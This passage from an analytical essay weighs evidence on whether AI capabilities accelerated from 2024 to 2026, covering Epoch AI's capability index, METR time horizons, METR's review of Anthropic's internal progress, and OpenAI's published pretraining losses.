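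Results at this scale may not carry over to commercial models. An idea that helps only in large training runs won't set a record in a speedrun that lasts a minute and a half, and a technique tuned for eight chips may not help on thousands. Some ideas do transfer, though. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon. The speedrun also leaves out reinforcement learning. Its history includes only successful attempts, so faster progress caused by an influx of contributors or AI agents could be mistaken for better ideas.

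### Dividing a thirtyfold gain

Suppose a new model has 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor, but the developer used five times as many operations to train it. Software supplied the remaining factor of 30 ÷ 5 = 6. On a log scale, software accounts for 53% of the gain and the additional operations for 47%.

Whether this points to a break depends on how long the sixfold gain took. The table compares three periods against a trend of sixfold a year.

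| | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gain, as a yearly rate | 36× | 6× | 2.4× |
| Gain the trend would have produced | 2.4× | 6× | 36× |
| Pace compared with the trend, on a log scale | Double | The same | Half |

If the gain took two years, software progress has slowed to half its usual pace, even though the new model is as impressive as it would have been after six months.

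If a model makes a year's worth of trend progress in six months, the pace has doubled, but one model is weak evidence. Its gain is 2.4 times what the trend predicts for six months, a difference of 0.9 in natural logarithms. If AI software is as volatile as DNA sequencing was, with a yearly volatility of 0.83, the usual deviation over six months is 0.59, and the gain is only 1.5 standard errors above trend. If the yearly volatility is 0.3, the gain is more than four standard errors above trend. AI's record is too short to tell which figure is closer.

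The estimate of training computation matters just as much. If the new run used ten times as much computation as the old one instead of five, software contributed only a factor of three. A threefold gain in six months is ninefold a year, about 1.2 times the trend's pace on a log scale.

Release dates can also give the wrong interval for measuring progress. Suppose the developer settled the old model's methods a year before releasing it, but kept improving the new model's methods until launch. Then 18 months of research separate the two models, even though their releases are six months apart. A sixfold gain over 18 months is 3.3-fold a year, which is below the trend.

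## Did AI capabilities accelerate in 2024, and again since?

Two of the best-known measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Time horizons, which METR measures on its own set of tasks, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

A change of 7 points a year takes about a year and a half to detect when one model arrives each quarter, so the ECI break became clear only in late 2025. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. An extra 7 points a year over the nineteen months between the break and that model adds up to 11 points, so without the break the frontier would have been at about 143.

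The slope before the break is less certain than the slope after it. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with scores from before 2023, which leaves only 16 months of better data before the break. If the earlier slope was 11 points a year, progress sped up by about a third rather than 90%.

### How fast time horizons grow

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026 METR switched to a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new estimates, concludes that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold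 before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's plot had a doubling time of four months before its November 2026 update.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend | 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| Recent pace, as of January 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |
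| METR's plot before the November 2026 update | 4 months | 8× |

The pace rose by 14% to 94%, depending on which rows one compares. Epoch AI's figure of 40% is near the middle of that range.

The steepest estimate also comes after METR's January revision of the test, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 previously tested models, partly because some were no longer available. Most of the new horizons fell within the old uncertainty ranges, but the trend through them was noticeably steeper. Shifts in the same direction can add up to a different slope even when each is too small to matter for any one model.

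### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It built the last two from the models' results on individual questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

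P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

| Curve | Form | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | A jump and a new slope for reasoning models |
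| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration set by the exponent p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | A rate that grows by a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | An infinite value at date t₀ |

It ranked the curves by how well they predicted later models. The first forecasts on the ECI used data only up to June 2024, so the curves predicted the era of reasoning models mostly from older models.

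Alternatives outperformed the straight line on three of the four measures. The reasoning split did best across those three, giving reasoning models a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. But several of the upward curves also predicted well on each measure, so the study establishes that progress sped up but not how fast it is now. Which model is right matters a great deal for forecasts, because the split implies steady progress from now on while the hyperbola implies runaway progress.

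The split also has an advantage that the test can't fully remove, because Epoch AI divided the models into reasoning and non-reasoning after progress had visibly sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Bruce Hansen's warning about the 1974 oil shock applies here too. Testing on later data guards against fitting a curve to noise, but not against choosing a category because it was already known to work.

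On the WeirdML index, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests the straight-line result arose because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. The index's short record from before reasoning models would explain the result equally well.

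These fits can't show whether a second acceleration followed the first. The bent line allows only one change of slope, and the reasoning split puts every reasoning model from 2024 to 2026 on the same line. If progress had sped up again in late 2025, one of the upward curves would probably have fit the data without showing the second acceleration separately.

### Why progress sped up

Within a few months in 2024, developers began using more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and each answer used more computation. Epoch AI groups these changes under the label "reasoning models" and says the category has no sharp boundary. Because the changes coincided, the timing of the break cannot show which one mattered most.

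The reasoning split, with its jump and new slope, is compatible with the April 2024 break in the ECI, even though OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, five months later, in September. A search for a bend will give too early a date if the real change included a jump. A bend in April that adds 7 points a year to the slope produces an excess of about 3 points by September. A jump of 3 points in September, followed by the same steeper slope, would give an identical line from then on.

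If the main cause was more computation per answer, the faster trend should be temporary. Developers can let a model think ten times as long, but each such increase multiplies the cost of every answer. Once spending per answer levels off, progress should return to its old rate, though the capabilities already gained would remain. The WeirdML result fits this explanation loosely, because five attempts without tools leave a model less room to turn extra computation into better results. But better software keeps making models cheaper to run at a given level of ability, so capabilities could have kept rising even if developers had held the cost of each answer constant. Measuring how much of the acceleration came from spending would require comparing old and new models at the same cost per task.

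Reinforcement learning could also produce a temporary burst of progress. Suppose it takes up 1% of a model's training computation. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total by a further 83%, and a third makes it five and a half times as large. Developers can therefore scale up reinforcement learning quickly while it is small, but once it rivals pretraining it can grow only as fast as their total computation. *METR Time Horizons* predicts on these grounds that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027.

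If that is right, the 2024 slope change will look in hindsight like a level jump spread over two or three years. It is unclear whether the slowdown has begun. METR's November 2026 plot still shows exponential growth in some capabilities, but slower growth could also be exponential.

The argument also implies that scaling up reinforcement learning should have brought very fast gains in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had found this fairly compelling and thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. By then he saw progress about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite much more reinforcement learning and several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about half a year later, according to METR's central estimate. So reinforcement learning may well have made the trend steeper, but through a series of ordinary-looking releases.

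### Could the measures share one error?

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence if the same flaw affects both. Both rely heavily on programming and mathematics tasks, which a computer can check and which are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. If developers began in 2024 to train heavily on problems that resemble the tests, both measures would have sped up while progress at other work continued at its old rate. Benchmark builders add to the problem by choosing questions that current models are just beginning to solve. The mathematics index adds little independent evidence, because Epoch AI built most of it from results in its own benchmark collection.

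Epoch AI accepts that its findings may not hold for work that is harder to check. In that case the speed-up would be narrow but still real, because a model that has become much better at programming is more capable even if its judgement has not improved.

A more serious possibility is that the scale itself has a bend in it. Because ECI points have no natural unit, progress would seem to accelerate if models reached a part of the scale where points were easier to gain. (The choice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to fix the scale can't cause this, because it only stretches or shifts the whole scale evenly.)

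One can test whether a bend in the trend comes from a flaw in the scale by looking at each developer separately. Such a flaw would affect each company when its models reached a particular score, whatever the date. As nostalgebraist observed, OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's did not, even though their models crossed much of the same range of scores. This points to a change at OpenAI, though the comparison rests on few models from each company.

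Time horizons are at least measured in a unit from outside AI, the time a person needs for a task, but that time may not track difficulty for an AI evenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones therefore takes only a small improvement in a model, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, takes a much larger one.

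Fithian's result makes the 2024 break look more real. Counting back from a time horizon of about five hours in November 2025, using the doubling times for 2025 and 2024, puts the frontier at 30 minutes in the second half of 2024. Until then, models were in the easy stretch, where their time horizons grew faster than their ability. If ability had kept growing at the same rate, growth in time horizons should have slowed after that. It sped up instead, so on Fithian's scale ability must have accelerated by more than METR's doubling times suggest.

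### How much the horizons depend on METR's choices

METR has no task on which it can read off a model's horizon directly. Its set contains about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

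Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. In a March 2026 review of its own assumptions, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 because, without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

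Other choices had effects of a similar size. METR has published about 15% of the tasks, and leaving these out cut the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which the model did especially well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the published tasks.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by about a third but made little difference to models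 before Opus 4.5.

Errors that affect only the newest models are the most likely to create a false acceleration. The table shows how much difference they could make to a trend that has run at tenfold a year for two years, if only the final point changes.

| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time over two years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard estimate | 12 h | 3.6 months |
| Success on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 3.9 months |
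| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 4.0 months |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.1 months |
| Unpublished tasks, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.4 months |

Even the lowest horizon gives a doubling time far below seven months. The calculation also exaggerates the effect, because a fitted trend line depends on all the models, not just the last one. The broad acceleration since 2024 therefore still holds, but a further speed-up that depended on one or two recent models might not.

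The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. The reanalysis allowed for error in those averages, for researchers' guesses where nobody had finished, and for people who had tried and failed. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's noise correction shortened them. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 either way.

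Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the line up on a logarithmic scale but doesn't change its slope. The doubling time can therefore be estimated well even when it's unclear whether a model's horizon is five hours or twenty.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, though only METR has the data to test this. Suppose horizons appear to have risen from 15 minutes to 8 hours, which is five doublings. If the person who timed the 15-minute tasks would have needed 16 hours for the 8-hour tasks, the true increase is six doublings in the same period. METR's chart would then understate recent progress, and it might hide part of an acceleration.

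### When models have nearly solved the test

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours at that point. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, which was half the predicted year-end level by early February. Taken literally, the increase between the two models implies a doubling every two months.

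But the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model would have reached 6.4 hours at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and 7.7 hours at one every four months. Both figures lie within the range, so the result is consistent with a second acceleration, with only the first, or with none.

The range is so wide because Opus 4.6 was near the limit of what the test could measure. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and people had completed only 5 of its 31 long tasks under timed conditions. The standard fit gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which makes *β* about 0.6. With a curve that shallow, raising the chance of success on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon to about 24 hours. Ten percentage points on 31 tasks is about three tasks, so a few lucky results could look like four months of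 progress.

The same weakness can also hide a break, because once a model solves nearly every task, a much better successor can hardly score higher, and its estimated horizon depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. New tasks restore room for improvement, but if METR overestimates how long they take people, measured horizons will jump when it adds them, unless it tests the older models on them too.

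In its update of 20 November 2026, METR tried to deal with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on work relevant to AI research and fitted both time horizons and METR's own capability index, the MCI. They say in their full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure" as they improve. The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones.

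Results differ sharply between kinds of task. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some capabilities and weaker results where the work requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had warned in April that the acceleration it had reported might not extend to work of this kind. The new results are consistent with that warning but don't confirm it, because a single low score doesn't show how fast models are improving. Models could also be getting better at designing evaluations without yet producing a useful one, and a test with no successes would not detect that improvement.

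Some forecasters estimate time horizons from ECI scores because the strongest models cluster near the top of METR's test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the trend, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is weak evidence about the trend, because it covers only four months at one company and the tasks were different. It is stronger evidence against treating an extrapolated horizon as the length of job a model can do at work.

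## Did Anthropic's progress double in speed after October 2025?

Until 2026, Anthropic's largest models were called Opus, and its smaller ones Sonnet and Haiku. In April 2026 the company announced a larger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above Anthropic's trend on the AECI. That score started the argument over whether Anthropic's progress has sped up.

### A larger model or a faster trend?

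In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the technical document that comes with a new model), Anthropic fitted a line through eight earlier models, ending with Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored only 1 point above the line.

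Size could explain both scores. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If Anthropic's methods were improving at their usual pace, a new Opus would stay on the old line and a much bigger model trained with the same methods would score above it. Scores for later models of the bigger size would then follow a line parallel to the old one, which is a level jump.

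A faster trend could explain Mythos Preview's score as well as the model's size could, but Opus 4.7's score is mild evidence for the size explanation. If the pace had doubled when Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.7, should have been about 5 points above the old line by April. Opus 4.7 fell 4 points short of that, which is slightly more than the uncertainty in a single score of about 3 points either way. The evidence is only mild because Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's best model, and faster progress at the frontier may take a while to reach smaller models.

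Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up depended heavily on the break date. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes two of them. With a break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate fits a slope to only two months of progress, so it mostly measures how surprising one model, Mythos Preview, was. Taken literally, it implies that Anthropic made 8.6 months of progress in two months. At that pace, time horizons would double about once a month, and by the end of 2026 models could do tasks that take a person five years. The essay considers this scenario but concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

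Other observers that spring had more ordinary explanations. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the public ECI. Anthropic could also have scaled up its training run by an amount it couldn't repeat, which would make some progress arrive early without raising the long-run rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Mythos had taken about 10^27 operations to train, which would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend. But Kaplan has since said that outside estimates of Anthropic's training computation were typically too high.

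The index itself could also have caused the apparent speed-up. Todd guessed that Anthropic's version, the AECI, contains more programming and agent tasks than the public one, which depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. If so, a model unusually good at programming would stand out more on the AECI.

Hardly anyone credited AI with the jump. Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", and that it had interviewed the people involved to check. It did not publish the details because it considered them too sensitive.

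### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose over the following months. In August, it stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the warning threshold.

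METR obtained these figures during a much broader investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published the result on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR had no access to the models themselves and did not ask for it.

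METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Outsiders can check little of the result. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even when unredacted.

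### From 1.1 to 2.9

METR's main public estimate is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then. Its chart shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15. The 95% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval captured all the uncertainty, the estimate would be more than four standard errors from a ratio of 1, which is enough to reject "no change" even in a test that allows for searching for the break date.

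But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because the AECI, like the ECI, has no natural unit. Suppose models gained 15 points in one year and 29 in the next. If we judged task difficulty differently and the upper part of the scale shrank by 40%, the second gain would be about 17 points, and the ratio of the two gains would fall from 1.9 to under 1.2. The benchmark data are therefore better evidence that progress accelerated than of how much, and at the low end of the range the acceleration is very small.

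Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which can happen because the index calculates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of all the models in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR judged that progress had sped up about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Most of the team agreed with this estimate, which combines the benchmark results with the redacted evidence. The benchmark ratio alone can't support a more precise estimate, and readers have to take the redacted evidence on trust.

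Prior expectations probably did not produce the result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### What the unreleased models add

The unreleased models rule out the simple explanation that Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same, because a one-time jump and a steeper slope predict different results for October. The public models alone are not enough to rule it out.

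If Anthropic's old trend was 13.6 points a year, a one-time jump of 5.8 points in April 2026 would have left new models 5.8 points above that trend in October 2026. A slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 would have put them 6 points above it in April and 12 in October. The two explanations were almost indistinguishable in April, but by October their predictions differed by twice the usual error in a score. The newer internal models kept moving further above the old trend, as expected if the slope had changed. Mowshowitz notes that adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in the system card of a Haiku model, to 1.9.

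METR dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, so that it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The choice of date matters because, when progress is 29 points a year, moving a model two months earlier puts it almost 5 points further above the trend. Dating old models by public release and new ones by internal release would make a steady trend appear to bend upward.

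Evidence against a jump alone doesn't count against a jump plus a steeper slope. When dprkay fitted both, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Since researchers need time to make use of a new model, he also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which raised the ratio to 1.69. He finds it hard to drop the jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 when both came out.

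The smaller models' progress complicates the size explanation. dprkay found that models outside the Mythos family had recently improved by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. At those rates, the smaller models would close a 5-point gap in less than a year, and Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line. If size alone had put Mythos ahead, smaller models should have stayed behind. But they could have caught up by training on Mythos's outputs, so their rapid progress may not show how fast Anthropic's best methods are improving. dprkay considers this only a partial explanation.

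METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the idea that Anthropic simply achieved future progress early through an oversized training run. However, the supporting data are not public, and Mythos could still have been an unusually large run within a steady long-term trend.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

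METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If progress is actually only 1.3 times as fast, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace.

The 80% figure is a subjective judgement about October 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's statement that people were responsible for the advances in Mythos. But if the pace has been about double the old rate since then, the contribution from those other factors must have shrunk just as AI's grew to replace it. A simpler explanation is that the pace rose in stages. dprkay thinks progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently.

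Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, points out that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The public evidence comes mostly from interviews. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI. However, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that was unrelated to AI and that Anthropic redacted. The staff as a whole had no consensus.

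Anthropic's staff polls give much larger numbers. In spring 2026, the company asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with having no AI. The 130 answers averaged about fourfold. Staff chose from fixed options after reading an example that mentioned a factor of 1.25. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji and put the effect of the best internal model on their own work at about twelvefold.

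There are good reasons not to take these figures literally. Anthropic warned that quick answers would be unreliable, partly because employees were doing different kinds of work than when models were weaker. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thought it very unlikely that AI was speeding up employees' work fourfold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and for counting a missing answer as a negative one. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

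If employees exaggerate by the same factor each time, the tripling from four to twelve would still show a real increase in the usefulness of AI. But that factor may have changed, because someone who has switched to tasks that suit AI will report a bigger benefit even if their overall output has changed little. And a researcher who prepares an experiment twelve times faster still has to wait for it to run.

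Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's published data should make us doubt METR's attribution. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a similar benefit. OpenAI researchers' use of AI rose steeply after July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This evidence is relevant but indirect, since AI could also help researchers choose better experiments without running more.

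### A reinforcement-learning boost that came a year late

nostalgebraist, who observed that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace only once, offers an explanation that needs no AI assistance. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because they were not yet good enough. The usual explanation was reinforcement learning on a large scale. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up, which is visible even in ordinary ECI scores for public models, shouldn't be the same boost arriving later.

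Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the proposed break. If nostalgebraist is right, the company must not have scaled up reinforcement learning enough to change its trend until later that year. That is possible, since a company can release a reasoning model before training one on a very large scale.

METR's finding about training computation doesn't settle this either. A company can keep its total computation growing at the usual rate while moving a larger share to reinforcement learning, and its scores may rise faster as a result. METR saw measures of both pretraining and reinforcement learning, along with the computation each used, and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October 2026. But outsiders would need to see that comparison to settle the question themselves.

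METR and nostalgebraist could both be partly right. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration in 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI assistance were important, and AI assistance may have kept it going. The two disagree most about what would happen if Anthropic's researchers lost their AI tools today. METR's view implies that most of the extra speed would disappear, while nostalgebraist's implies that most of it would remain.

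### Tests and baselines that could inflate the figure

Overfitting means a model has improved on particular tests without a matching gain in general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks more than to public ones. A constant amount of overfitting would raise every score equally and leave the slope unchanged, so overfitting could make progress appear to accelerate only if it increased after October 2025. If overfitting added 7 points over the following year, the real gain would be 22 points instead of 29, and progress would have sped up by a factor of about 1.5.

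A distortion in the index's scale is a less convincing explanation on its own, because nostalgebraist reads the public ECI as showing roughly linear progress by OpenAI after 2024. But the AECI uses different tests, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already answer most of the questions correctly.

METR also warns that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before October 2025. The size of the speed-up is quite sensitive to that earlier slope. Anthropic's own estimates of it range from 13.6 to 15.7 points a year, which give speed-ups of 2.1 and 1.8 times when compared with a recent slope of 29. If the company's normal pace had been 18 points a year, the speed-up would be 1.6 times.

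A slow baseline makes the speedup ratio too large but doesn't change the recent slope. The recent slope matters more for predicting how capable Anthropic's models will be in a year. The baseline matters mainly for deciding what caused the change, because faster progress needs no new explanation if the company is recovering from a slow period.

### Forecasts for 2027

The table shows what each explanation implies through 2027, using METR's recent slope of 29 points a year and an old slope of 15.

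| Explanation | AECI points gained in 2027 | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump from a larger model | About 15 | New models run parallel to the old line |
| Jump plus a steeper slope | 27–29 | Little further change in pace |
| Late boost from reinforcement learning | About 29 at first, perhaps less later | Anthropic slows if it can't scale reinforcement learning further |
| AI assistance that keeps improving | More than 29 | Other companies with similar tools also speed up |
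| Growing overfitting | Up to 29 | Smaller gains on new tests and in practical work |

The jump with a steeper slope and METR's single bend give almost the same forecast, even though their ratios of 1.63 and 1.9 look different. dprkay's range for the recent Mythos slope includes METR's figure, so the two fits differ mostly in how they describe past progress.

The late-boost explanation leads to a less definite prediction for 2027. OpenAI's faster trend lasted well beyond its first year, so Anthropic's could too. But dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of Anthropic's training computation is already too large to double again. If so, and if reinforcement learning was the main cause of the faster pace, progress should slow towards its earlier rate.

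AI assistance could speed up progress further, because each generation of models would help more with the next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

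If Anthropic returned to 15 points a year, about twelve months of quarterly releases would be enough to detect the slowdown. A further increase of 7 or 8 points a year would take about a year and a half to confirm. Both estimates assume that the tests still have room to measure improvement, but Anthropic's benchmarks are already running short of room.

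## What does the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 show?

Capability indices and time horizons measure finished models, while pretraining loss can reveal a change at an earlier stage of training. Companies rarely publish it because it would show competitors how good their methods are. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task, and Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better compressors.

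The table lists the figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
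| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, was the exception. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026. GPT-6.2 was far ahead of GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model was further ahead.

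### How solid is the sevenfold figure?

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold speed-up, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, by fitting a line with one bend. Other ways of fitting the trend give a fourfold to tenfold speed-up, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

A fall this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, one and a half times the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But the steep part of the line is based on a handful of models, too few to show whether the new rate will last.

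The slow part of the fitted line is also misleading, because it averages one large gain in OpenAI's pretraining with the years of hardly any improvement that followed. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate of 0.022 a year.

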